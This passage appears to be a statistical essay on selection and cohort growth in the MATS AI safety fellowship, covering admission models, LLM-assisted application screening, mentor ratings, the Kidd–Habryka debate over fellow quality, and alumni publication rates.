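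With 126 places and 2,203 applicants, the admission rate p is 5.7%, the admission cutoff z is 1.58 and φ(z) is 0.115. The average fellow is therefore 1.00 standard deviations above the average applicant, and the last fellow admitted is 0.79 above. The table also shows the same figures for a cohort twice as large.

| Places | Applicants | Average fellow | Last fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 2,203 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
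| 252 | 2,203 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 252 | 4,406, all equally strong | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 252 | 6,609, all equally strong | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 252 | 4,406, new ones weaker by 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 252 | 4,406, new ones weaker by 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

With the same applicants, doubling the cohort lowers the average by roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. The 126 added fellows average 0.69, compared with 1.00 for the original group. But individuals vary so much that a randomly chosen newcomer would outperform a randomly chosen original fellow about 40% of the time.

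In the last row, the new applicants are half a standard deviation weaker, and the program ends up with worse fellows than if they had never applied (0.81 instead of 0.85). This happens because the selection score is inaccurate. New applicants win 95 of the 252 places but average only 0.56 as fellows, and some of them displace stronger people from the original pool. The program breaks even when the gap is a little under 0.4 standard deviations. Advertising more widely can therefore make the cohort worse, unless the program finds a better test or takes into account where each applicant came from.

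A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that fellows have improved. By the same formula, admitting 31 of 94 applicants in Summer 2022 gives fellows who average 0.55 standard deviations above their own pool. The Summer 2026 fellows would be better only if the 2022 applicants were less than about 0.45 standard deviations stronger than the 2026 applicants. That is uncertain, since the few people who had heard of MATS in 2022 may have been unusually committed.

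The results scale with the correlation. Doubling the cohort lowers the average by 0.09 at a correlation of 0.3 and by 0.22 at 0.7. A program that is worse at telling applicants apart loses less by admitting more of them, but its fellows were also closer to the average applicant to begin with. A correlation of 0.5 seems plausible for a careful process. Schmidt (1998) reviewed ways to select employees and found that the best pairs of methods, such as a test of mental ability and a structured interview, had correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 with job performance.

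### If a few fellows produce most of the impact

Performance on a bell curve may be the wrong thing to measure if a few people account for most of the impact, as Rocket and colleagues think. That belief is one of their reasons for a demanding application process, which they accept will discourage some good people from applying.

Suppose the model has a long tail, with each extra standard deviation of performance multiplying the value of a fellow's work by 7.4. The top tenth of applicants would then account for about three quarters of the value that the whole pool could produce. The original 126 fellows would produce 4.9 times as much value per person as the average applicant, and the next 126 would produce 2.4 times as much, so doubling the cohort would raise the total value by about half.

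A newcomer adds only half as much as an original fellow, which is a good reason not to expand if places are expensive or mentors are scarce. But the program is also rejecting many of the best applicants. It admits about nine of the top 22 with 126 places, and about 12 with 252. Those three or four extra people account for much of the expansion's value, and nobody can tell in advance which of the newcomers they are.

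Better selection would also help. If the program raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 and kept its 126 places, the total value would rise by a quarter, as much as if it added 59 places. At about $30,000 per fellow for stipend and compute alone, those places would cost about $1.8 million. MATS could therefore justify spending a lot on selection if it knew how to improve its accuracy that much.

Neel Nanda's training phase is one way to learn more about applicants before giving them a full place. In late 2023, he admitted 30 people to a month-long remote course that ended in a research sprint, and used the sprint to help choose the ten who continued. A trial like this costs much less than a place in the main program, and it lets a mentor see applicants do research. It still takes up the mentor's time, and a month for each of the 20 people who don't get in.

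### How well applications predict performance

The best evidence on MATS's selection is a set of about 30 unsigned analyses of its application data, dated May 10, 2026. The author wrote in the first person and used anonymized internal records, so they probably worked at or for MATS. They were probably not in charge of admissions, because MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* refers to "Sanyu" in the third person, and Sanyu Rajakumar runs the application process, according to MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*.

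The author probably also had a lot of help from AI. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* cites a file called CLAUDE.md, a name usually given to standing instructions for Anthropic's coding tool. The tables seem more reliable than the commentary, which sometimes contradicts them.

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that applications explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows, though its table gives 8% for Winter 2024-25, 34% for Summer 2025 and 26% for Winter 2026. The features included education, a coding test and a count of the applicant's skills at different levels. For the last two cohorts, they also included reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publication record.

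Even these percentages probably overstate how well the same features would predict a new cohort. Each regression used only 55 to 67 fellows, and in samples that small, several useless measures will explain some of the variation by luck. If the three skill levels counted as separate measures, the first cohort had five measures and the others had nine, so luck alone would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation on average. The standard correction for this reduces the three results to roughly zero, 23% and 12%.

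Range restriction causes an error in the other direction. Mentors rate only the people who got in, all of whom had strong applications. Their applications differ too little to explain much of the variation in their performance, even if the application was very good at separating fellows from everyone else. In the model above, the selection score explains 25% of the variation in performance across all applicants, but just under 5% among the 126 fellows. A figure like 8% is therefore compatible with fairly good selection.

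The mentors' ratings are a rough measure too. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. This may be because good researchers tend to be strong in all four areas, or because mentors who like a fellow give high marks on all four. No application form could predict the part of a rating that depends on how generous the mentor is.

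#### The coding test

MATS began paying for an outside coding test in Winter 2023-24, when it could afford to test only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares scores from later cohorts with admission decisions and mentors' ratings of fellows. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a better coding score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But among fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were -0.11, -0.18 and 0.02. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

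Range restriction makes this less damning than it looks. Someone with a poor coding score usually gets in only if the rest of their application is excellent, so fellows with low scores tend to have other strengths. Those strengths can hide a real benefit of coding skill or even make it look like a drawback. The test also can't distinguish between fellows with perfect scores, who made up 40% of the people MATS accepted in Winter 2023-24, compared with 15% of applicants.

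MATS can reasonably conclude that the test doesn't help it choose between already strong candidates. To learn whether the test helps screen out weak ones, MATS would have to admit some low scorers without regard to their other strengths, for example by giving a few places to finalists at random.

According to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records were the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later publications. This isn't very surprising, and a program that relied heavily on these scores would favor people who already have research careers.

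### Screening 2,203 applications

MATS partly centralized its review of applicants for Winter 2026 and fully centralized it for Summer 2026, according to its *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* In the new process, a language model first screened out people who clearly fell short, only 212 of the 2,203 applicants. A language model then graded the rest against a rubric. In the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the central score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%, and research experience counted for less if it was far from the streams' work.

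This left 804 finalists, who applied to individual streams. The streams followed up with 519 of them, usually with an interview or a work test, and ranked 189. The 63 ranked finalists who got no offer went on a waiting list.

Central review spared mentors from reading the weakest applications, but they still had many to read. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 applications to 46 streams, or about 200 per stream. A language model had also advised each stream on which people to consider. It recommended 97.7% of the people the streams later ranked, but it also recommended 91% of all applicants. Its advice was still somewhat informative, since streams ranked 5.9% of the people it recommended strongly, 2.1% of those it recommended weakly and 0.7% of those it advised against.

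The central score was somewhat more informative. In 82% of comparisons across the whole empirical pool, an applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher central score than one whom no stream ranked. Among finalists, this falls to 68%. The first figure overstates the agreement between the score and the streams' choices, because MATS used the score to choose finalists and streams could not rank people they never saw. The second understates it, because finalists' scores span a narrower range. The true figure is probably in between. Neither figure measures whether the people the streams chose became good fellows.

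An outside test gave a worse result. The megastream sent finalists a five-hour research engineering task, which 87 people completed. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between the central score and results on the task, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.17 to 0.26. These people had already passed several rounds, so a moderate correlation in the full pool could easily have disappeared among them.

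The analysis also recommends automatically rejecting finalists whose central score is below the 30th or 40th percentile. The data in MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* don't support this. Streams ranked 19% of finalists with scores in the lowest tenth, 7% in the next tenth, 30% in the third and 2% in the fourth. A cut-off at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 people streams ranked in this sample, some of whom may have scored low because their strengths lay in another track.

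Applicants who entered by other routes provide further evidence that the central score misses things. Of 23 applicants who had been through Nanda's training, 14 failed the central screen, and streams ranked eight of those 14, mostly through Nanda's own separate process. Nanda had seen them do research, which no résumé rubric could take into account. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda defends a laborious application on similar grounds, as a way to find the best people instead of those with the best credentials.

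MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes another exception. MATS let through 14 people who had failed the central screen but had excellent coding scores, and streams ranked five of them. The streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally. The analysis concludes that the exception was valuable, but the streams may just have liked high coding scores. Reviewers in earlier cohorts also liked them, and in those cohorts the scores didn't predict mentors' ratings.

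It isn't clear how much accuracy MATS loses by automating the review. For two earlier cohorts, human reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18% of the variation in mentors' ratings, while a language model's count of each applicant's skills explained only 5% and 6%. However, the full Summer 2026 rubric is much richer than that count, and nobody has tested it on the earlier cohorts.

Research on hiring offers some support for a central score. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues combined studies of employee selection and academic admissions, and found that a fixed formula predicted performance better than experts who weighed the same information in their heads. This is a reason to combine the evidence by formula, whether a person or a language model grades each part. But the formula can't make up for information nobody collected, such as how someone behaves when an experiment fails.

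Short applications create another problem, because applicants can have a language model write them. For Autumn 2026, MATS bans this unless a particular test or form allows it, and may disqualify anyone it catches. If a polished written answer no longer shows much about the applicant, programs will have to rely more on interviews and supervised tests, which are harder to run for thousands of people.

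### Filling places or setting a bar

A program can fix the number of fellows and admit the best applicants it can find, or it can admit everyone who is good enough. The difference matters most when the applicant pool changes. Suppose the pool in the model doubles in size with no change in quality. A program with 126 places raises its average fellow's quality to 1.14, but rejects another 126 people who would have got in before. A program that keeps its bar at 0.79 admits all 252. If the pool gets weaker, a program with fixed places lowers its standards without anyone deciding to, while a program with a fixed bar admits fewer fellows.

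Admitting a fixed number of fellows is much easier than admitting everyone above a fixed bar, because a program has to book housing, hire research managers and raise money months before it knows how good its applicants are. A bar also requires selectors to judge whether someone is good enough in absolute terms, which is harder than comparing two applicants. With empty desks and a budget to spend, they could easily decide that the next person is good enough after all.

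MATS plans a cohort size, but a mentor can leave a place empty. In Summer 2023, one mentor took nobody because none of the applicants met their standards. In the Summer 2026 data, four streams that hadn't dropped out ranked nobody, though this could be a gap in the records.

The waiting list of 63 people gives a rough idea of what might have happened if MATS had admitted everyone above a bar. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* points out that cohort size limits the number of offers but not the number of people streams can rank. If MATS had admitted everyone ranked by at least one stream, it would have had 189 fellows. In the model, the average fellow would then be at 0.91 and the last one admitted at 0.68. But a stream may rank people as backups in case others turn it down, so MATS couldn't have assumed that every stream had time for everyone on its list.

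Each stream has its own last fellow admitted. In Winter 2023-24, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, and someone who narrowly missed a place with a popular mentor may have been stronger than someone admitted elsewhere. Streams also select for different skills. According to MATS, interpretability streams in Summer 2026 put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while control streams put more on software engineering and soft skills. An extra place could therefore go to a very good applicant or a mediocre one, depending on which stream gets it.

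Running more cohorts raises the same issue as enlarging them. If the same people would have applied anyway, the third cohort that MATS now runs each year admits people from further down the list, as a larger cohort would. It may still attract people who couldn't make the other dates. It also lets rejected applicants reapply sooner, which partly makes up for errors in selection. Returning applicants do better than first-time ones, mainly because more of them reach the final stage.

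So far, "the best applicants" has meant those who would perform best as fellows. A program that mainly wants to bring people into the field should care more about who would gain the most from a place, and the strongest applicants may need it least. Athey (2026) studied two programs that helped women in Poland move into technology jobs. Both had too many applicants, so they assigned places at random. Women in different locations and at different career stages benefited from different programs. Matching applicants to programs with an algorithm would have done 11% better than letting experts choose whom to mentor. MATS chooses fellows for their fit with a mentor's research, so even a perfect version of its process might not pick the people whose careers the program would change most.

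## Whether fellows have become weaker as MATS has grown

People who know MATS well disagree about whether its fellows are getting better or worse. They argued about it in late 2025 in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by Ryan Kidd, then MATS's co-executive director. Kidd wanted the field to grow faster and didn't see why growth would lower its quality, since selective programs could reject weak applicants. Kidd also expected growth to do more good overall even if the average researcher got worse.

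Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the LessWrong forum, objected that some people who are turned away come to see the selectors as opponents and try to look like whatever the selectors want, which makes evaluations less reliable. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years.

Habryka thought it "very very obvious" that the median fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts. Habryka wrote that by the end of a program, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. In Habryka's view, recent fellows might be better at machine learning, but they were worse contributors to the field. Kidd said the claim about half the fellows didn't match Kidd's own experience, and cited falling acceptance rates and rising mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements.

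Kidd's bar and Habryka's median can move in opposite directions. If the fellows in one cohort score 9, 9, 8, 5 and 5, and those in the next score 7, 7, 7, 6 and 6, the score of the last fellow admitted rises from 5 to 6 while the median falls from 8 to 7.

Someone who took part in both Summer 2023 and Summer 2025 guessed that the quality of fellows had gone down slightly. They said the earlier cohort had more people who impressed them a lot, but also more who were very incompetent.

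A narrower spread matters if a few people produce most of the impact. Suppose a cohort of 60 has an average score of 7.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a cohort of 98 has an average of 7.2 with a standard deviation of 0.9. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected number of people above 9.5 is about three in the smaller cohort and about 0.5 in the larger one. The smaller cohort could therefore easily contribute more, despite its lower average.

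The same alumnus thought Habryka's claim about existential risk was "somewhat true". They had met fellows in 2025 who seemed never to have thought about the subject, but believed most fellows were very concerned about it. In a poll the alumnus ran, a significant minority of respondents had pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the danger from AI.

None of this gives a reliable percentage of fellows who can't explain the risk. Even if Habryka had questioned 20 randomly chosen fellows and ten had failed to explain it, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The fellows someone happens to talk to at an event aren't a random sample, and Habryka gave no comparable figure for an earlier cohort.

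### A changing pool of applicants

Acceptance rates are weak evidence of fellows' quality because they depend on who applies. Kidd later wrote that they weren't meant as counter-evidence on their own. Habryka's theory predicts that they will fall, since a more prestigious program attracts more people who are good at impressing selectors.

Kidd also offered to bet that SPAR's fellows have less impact on average than MATS's. Habryka agreed, but pointed out that this would only show that MATS's selection was better than nothing. The comparison doesn't show whether MATS's own fellows have improved.

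Another commenter suggested a simpler reason for a decline. The first cohorts could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and many of those people have now been through the program. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there were 200 such people in 2022, another 50 appear each year, and MATS always admits them first. Once MATS has admitted the backlog, it can admit only 50 such people a year, however many fellows it takes.

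| Cohorts | Places | Long-interested people available | Share of places they fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 and Winter 2022–23 | 89 | 200 | 100% |
| Summer 2023 and Winter 2023–24 | 123 | 161 | 100% |
| Summer 2024 and Winter 2024–25 | about 175 | 88 | 50% |
| Summer 2025 and Winter 2026 | 185 | 50 | 27% |

The share of fellows with a long-standing interest in AI safety drops by almost three quarters, even though MATS's selection is equally good throughout. Bigger cohorts only use up the initial supply of such people sooner. If MATS had kept admitting 89 people a year, it would have run short in the fourth year instead of the third. The newcomers may be just as able, and a program meant to bring people into the field should arguably prefer them.

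Applicants' formal education, by contrast, rose for a while. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% for Summer 2024 to 28% for Winter 2026, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. Its commentary describes the opposite trend, perhaps because the doctoral share then drops to 8% for Summer 2026. But the categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, so the drop probably reflects missing data. Applicants may therefore have arrived with more research training and less background in AI safety, which would fit both Kidd's account and Habryka's.

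### Mentors' ratings from 2024 to 2026

Habryka found mentors' ratings the most interesting of Kidd's four measures. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports these ratings, out of 10, for four cohorts.

| Cohort | Fellows | Ratings | Mean | Middle half of ratings | Share at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38–8.12 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 80–90 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50–8.00 | 33% |
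| Summer 2025 | 98 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56–7.75 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75–8.25 | 40% |

Some rows have more ratings than fellows, probably because some fellows had two mentors who each rated them. The 22% for Summer 2024 is too low if the other figures in its row are right. A quarter of the ratings were 8.12 or higher, so at least a quarter were above 8. The jump to 33% in the next cohort is therefore smaller than it looks.

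When Kidd wrote that mentors' ratings had consistently increased, the Winter 2026 cohort hadn't started, and the three averages available were 7.20, 7.34 and, most recently, 7.16. Kidd may have meant earlier cohorts or a different question. A forum user called yams, who seems to have worked at MATS, wrote that the Summer 2024 cohort was larger than any before it and, judging by mentors' feedback, more "skill-dense", but gave no figures. The published ratings neither rose steadily before the exchange nor declined as Habryka's view would suggest.

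The later rise from 7.16 to 7.52 is the largest change between consecutive cohorts. MATS doesn't give standard deviations, but the quartiles allow an estimate. On a bell curve, the middle half of the scores spans 1.35 standard deviations, which implies about 0.88 for Summer 2025 and 1.11 for Winter 2026. Then

standard error of the difference = √(0.88²/106 + 1.11²/93) ≈ 0.14

The rise of 0.36 is about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 80 times. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

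This estimate makes the rise look more certain than it is. It treats each rating as independent, but one generous mentor may rate several fellows. If that increased the standard error by 40%, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 12 or 13. The comparison was also chosen after the fact, as the biggest jump. If all four averages are tested together, using the same estimated spreads, differences this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. There may have been a real improvement in Winter 2026, but the evidence is modest.

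The two summer cohorts have almost the same average, and both are below the two winter cohorts. Between the two winter cohorts, the average rose by only 0.18, which is well within what chance could produce. Summer averages might be lower because those cohorts attract more students or because mentors have less time in summer, but four cohorts are too few to tell a seasonal pattern from a coincidence.

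These cohorts were all about the same size, which is the bigger problem for the argument about growth. MATS grew from 31 fellows to about 90 before the ratings begin, and to about 120 after they end. The largest of the four cohorts has the lowest average rating, but by a trivial margin.

A moderate effect of cohort size probably wouldn't show up in the ratings anyway. In the model in the previous section, doubling a cohort from the same pool lowers the average fellow by about 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly 0.2 points on the mentors' scale. Two cohorts of 90 would differ by more than 0.3 points one time in 20 by chance. Reliably detecting a 0.2-point drop would take more than 400 ratings per cohort.

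The typical fellow could also have been slightly better in 2022 even though MATS now trains more excellent people. If the Summer 2025 ratings follow a bell curve, the best 31 of the 98 fellows averaged about 8.15, and the 31 fellows of Summer 2022 would have needed the same average to match them. That is a full point above the typical 2025 fellow, but part of that difference comes from luck and generous mentors, so the true gap is smaller.

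### What the ratings measure

Mentors change from one cohort to the next, and each mostly rates their own fellows. If new mentors gave half the ratings in Winter 2026 and scored 0.7 points more generously than the mentors they replaced, that would account for almost all of the rise in ratings. Mentor selection also changed over these years. After Winter 2023-24, Rocket and colleagues announced plans for an advisory board to help choose mentors. Habryka guessed that ratings were rising because more mentors wanted little besides machine learning skill, and MATS had become good at finding people who had it. Kidd thought this was basically right.

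The averages also depend on the scoring formula. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the program's own overall scores for Winter 2024-25 and Summer 2025 averaged between 6.98 and 7.10. The table above shows 7.34 and 7.16 for those cohorts because it uses the plain average of four scores. For Winter 2024-25, the choice of formula makes a difference of at least 0.24 points, about as much as many of the changes between cohorts.

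The average gives equal weight to the qualities Habryka worries about (knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission) and the technical skills Kidd emphasizes. If a cohort gained a point on each of the two technical scores and lost a point on each of the other two, its average wouldn't change.

A single overall impression accounts for most of the variation in these scores. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* concludes that predicting the average is essentially the same as predicting any one of the four scores. But a second factor explains another 21% to 23% of the variation in every cohort, about two to three and a half times as much as the third factor. MATS doesn't publish what this factor consists of, but it could be the difference between technical skill and understanding of AI risk, which would make it the part most relevant to the dispute.

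Coding scores provide some evidence that the four ratings aren't interchangeable. These are the correlations among fellows between the coding test and each rating:

| Cohort | Domain skill | Research execution | AI safety knowledge | Commitment to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | -0.06 | -0.09 | -0.18 | -0.29 |
| Summer 2025 | -0.12 | -0.08 | -0.33 | -0.33 |
| Winter 2026 | +0.08 | -0.04 | +0.05 | -0.14 |

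In the first two cohorts, fellows who did better on the test tended to get lower ratings for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, while their technical ratings were only slightly lower. MATS describes the correlations as small and inconsistent, which is fair for the table as a whole, but with 70 fellows, a correlation of -0.33 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Selection could explain this, if MATS admitted some people for their coding and others for their understanding of the field. A program that gave more weight to coding could then lose some of the people admitted for their understanding. In any case, rising coding scores are poor evidence that fellows are improving, because coding scores don't predict mentors' ratings, even of technical skill.

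Kidd wrote in an earlier exchange (*All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*) that many applicants had top scores on both this test and a general aptitude test. A higher average therefore can't show whether the best fellows have become better.

Mentors' ratings also correlate only weakly with reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts from Winter 2024-25 to Winter 2026. It describes the correlation as decreasing, but with 72 to 98 fellows per cohort, chance could easily produce those differences.

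The low agreement between mentors and reviewers is more important than the trend. If both scores measured the same general quality, and half the variation in each was error, the correlation would be about 0.5. Some disagreement is natural because mentors see months of work, while reviewers read one document. Reviewers may also care more about whether a project would reduce the risk from AI, and mentors about whether the fellow can carry it out, which would be another version of the disagreement between Habryka and Kidd.

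### Whether fellows care about the risk

Mentors in Winter 2023-24 rated how motivated each fellow was to reduce the risk from AI. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows got at least 6. The rest, about one in seven, got 5 or lower. A 5 described someone who was partly motivated but might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient.

MATS offered these figures as reassurance that fellows weren't mainly after well-paid jobs at AI companies, but a critic objected that many of the mentors worked at those companies themselves. Mentors who have taken such jobs might not notice when a fellow wants one for the wrong reasons.

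MATS replied that company mentors had in fact been less generous. Their average rating was 7.3, compared with 8.0 from other mentors. Of the fellows rated 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at an AI company, compared with 27% of those rated 6 or higher. These percentages imply that about 29% of fellows with company mentors were rated 5 or lower, compared with about 8% of the rest. Only about nine fellows were rated that low, so one or two different ratings would change the comparison noticeably.

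The lower ratings might mean that company mentors were stricter, or that their fellows were less motivated. MATS thought both were probably true. The critic thought lower motivation was much more likely, and guessed that company mentors were, if anything, somewhat worse at judging motivation. If those mentors were also too generous, the real gap between the two groups of fellows was larger than 0.7 points.

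The ratings can't separate these explanations because mentors judged only their own fellows. MATS could have asked a few mentors from each group to interview the same fellows, without knowing whom those fellows worked with. It could also have used interviewers with no stake in where fellows ended up.

Even an accurate rating of motivation wouldn't test Habryka's claim about understanding, because a fellow can be committed to making AI safe and still struggle to explain how a system might become dangerous, or know the arguments well and not find them convincing. The later ratings cover knowledge and commitment separately, but MATS has published only an average that combines both with the technical scores.

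### What makes a good fellow

Kidd accepts that MATS has moved toward people who are good at carrying out research. More of its mentors now work on experiments instead of theory, and they mostly look for machine learning skills. Kidd would bet that the average fellow spends much more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, and calls this "a feature, not a bug". MATS has repeatedly tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but fewer fellows engaged with them than with its seminars.

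In Kidd's terms, MATS is mainly producing "Iterators", who develop an existing research agenda through experiments, and a smaller share of "Connectors", who come up with new theoretical approaches. Kidd thinks the number of strong Connectors has still generally grown because cohorts are larger. If their share fell from 20% of a cohort of 31 to 10% of a cohort of 98, for example, their number would rise from about six to about ten. Habryka doubts that these categories capture the important differences between people.

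Suppose an earlier fellow scores 6 for research execution and 8 for understanding of AI risk, and a more recent one scores 9 and 4. A mentor who puts 80% of the weight on execution would give the earlier fellow 6.4 and the recent one 8.0. A mentor who puts 70% on understanding would give them 7.4 and 5.5. The recent fellow scores higher whenever execution gets more than four sevenths of the weight. Kidd and Habryka could therefore agree on both fellows' scores for each skill and still disagree about whether MATS had improved.

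They do agree that people can often learn strategy and research judgment on the job, but Habryka is much more pessimistic about recruits who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk, because MATS has no say over what they do afterward. The companies that most want machine learning researchers also have the most money, so fellows without strong views are likely to end up working for them.

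Another commenter gave an example from recruiting workshops that ran between 2018 and 2020. The participant whom the workshops most obviously affected seemed uninterested in AI safety at first, then said they would work on it, but a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

The strongest argument on Kidd's side is that mentors know what their projects need, and many good projects need someone who can run experiments well. A fellow can build a useful tool for safety researchers without having a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe. But a mentor mostly wants the current project to succeed, while a funder may care more about what the fellow does over the next ten years. Letting mentors choose fellows works well for the funder's purpose only if the people who are best for the current project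 are also best over the longer term.

A MATS mentor in the discussion had a different complaint, that most of the projects they saw while walking around a recent poster session were "shallow". They didn't much mind whether technical researchers cared about existential risk, and preferred people who wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works. But they didn't compare the poster session with an earlier one, and a quick look at a poster is a rough way to judge three months of work.

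This mentor mostly blamed incentives. Fellows' careers benefit from a finished project that others can easily recognize, even if their mentor would prefer them to spend the time thinking. In 2017 the mentor spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety and writing a few blog posts. They believed this helped them think more deeply later, and for their latest cohort they chose fellows who would be happy to do the same. An applicant replied that they had struggled to find any stream like that and had been unsure whether to apply at all.

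The choice of mentors can change who applies and which applicants look good. One critic accused MATS of dropping nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, that both did important research, and that MATS had relied on expert advisers and feedback from fellows. The critic later called MATS the most impressively well-run organization they had encountered, but still thought it shouldn't leave the choice of mentors to a committee.

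John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a similar argument in the earlier exchange with Kidd. Wentworth thought stronger people tend to choose harder, more theoretical problems, so a program focused on more accessible work ends up with more "relatively-mid" researchers. In conversations and presentations, participants in PIBBSS, which supports more speculative research, seemed smarter and more experienced to Wentworth.

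Kidd disagreed that skill in one kind of research can be compared so directly with skill in another, or that theoretical work is always harder. Kidd also pointed out that PIBBSS had 12 fellows in its latest cohort, while MATS had 90. A typical MATS fellow could be less experienced than a typical PIBBSS fellow even if MATS had a larger number of experienced people. For example, the median age of the MATS cohort was 27, but its 12 oldest fellows had a median age of 35. Comparing only the top 12 from each program would unfairly favor MATS, because it has more people to choose from.

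Kidd expects that mentors may value knowledge of strategy more as AI takes over more of the work of running experiments. A fellow chosen mainly for coding skill in 2024 could then prove less useful than their mentor expected, even if the mentor's rating was accurate at the time.

### Data that could settle more of the dispute

MATS already has the four separate ratings for each cohort and could publish them. If scores for safety knowledge and commitment fell while those for technical skill rose, Kidd and Habryka would both be right about the trends that matter to them. If all four stayed level, the changes Habryka noticed would probably have another cause, such as which fellows go to which events.

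Habryka also asked for each mentor's ratings over time. This would remove the effect of replacing strict mentors with generous ones, but it would need several cohorts. Suppose 20 mentors each rate two fellows in one cohort and two in the next, and each mentor's ratings have a standard deviation of one point. The average change would have a standard error of 0.22, so it would have to be at least nearly half a point to be distinguishable from chance. Mentors' standards may also shift as they gain experience, and the mentors who return may be those whose earlier fellows did well.

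MATS could compare cohorts without depending on mentors by having old research plans scored. It could mix 50 plans from each of three cohorts, remove names and dates, and have two reviewers score every plan with the same rubric. At half an hour per review, this would take 150 hours. Reviewers could still guess the year from the topics and methods, and newer fellows may have had more help from AI, so the scores wouldn't measure ability alone.

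To test understanding of the risk, the alumnus of two cohorts proposed asking applicants basic questions without internet access, such as why training might give an AI system a drive for power. Applicants would soon learn to rehearse the answers, but fellows would have little reason to prepare if MATS asked them after admission and the results didn't affect their funding. Asking again at the end would show whether fellows who arrive with little background learn it during the program. MATS can't do this for past cohorts, but even one round of results would replace the guesses about whether half of fellows can explain the risk.

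The Summer 2026 cohort is the most useful one to add. MATS had no mentor ratings for that cohort when it wrote its analysis in May, but the main program has since finished, so MATS should now have its first ratings from a cohort of about 120 fellows. MATS also changed its selection process that summer, so a drop in ratings wouldn't prove that the larger size caused it. Looking separately at mentors who also took part in Summer 2025 would at least show whether they noticed a difference between the two cohorts.

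## Whether larger cohorts produce more safety researchers

Mentors' ratings measure how fellows do during the program, but most funders care more about what fellows do afterward. A program that doubles its cohort will have twice as many alumni, but it will produce more safety researchers only if it admits people who would not otherwise have entered the field and they do work that nobody else would have done equally well.

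Suppose a program adds 60 places, and 48 of the new fellows are working in AI safety two years later. If 36 of the 48 would have entered the field anyway, the program has brought in 12 people. If eight of those 12 hold jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have taken, the field has gained four researchers. Almost all the data that programs publish concern how many fellows later work in the field, which is the 48 in this example.

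### Publications by cohort

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts papers by alumni of five cohorts, as of May 2026. The table below combines fellows who did only the main program with those who also did the extension. Anyone who took part in two cohorts appears in the later one.

| Cohort | Alumni tracked | With at least one publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
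| Winter 2023–24 | 51 | 33 | 65% |
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 12 | 14% |

The last two rows are lower mostly because those fellows have had less time to publish. MATS points out that the Summer 2024 fellows had about two years, while the Winter 2026 fellows had only about six months. If four equally good cohorts each had 14% of their fellows publish within six months, 59% within a year and 77% eventually, their figures would match the last four rows almost exactly.

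The older cohorts are easier to compare. The Winter 2023-24 cohort was the smallest of the five and has had the most time to publish, yet a smaller share of its fellows have published than in the next two cohorts. The cohort had only 51 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The table is better evidence about totals. Summer 2024 has produced 57 published alumni, compared with 33 from the smaller cohort before it, and Summer 2025 had already reached 57 less than a year after it began. Larger cohorts have therefore produced more people who publish, though some of them would have published without MATS. Applications alone predict fairly well which fellows will publish. When MATS compared a fellow who later published with one who didn't, its predictions from application data ranked the one who published higher 72% to 78% of the time. Those figures are probably too high, because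 MATS tested the predictions on the same fellows it used to make them.

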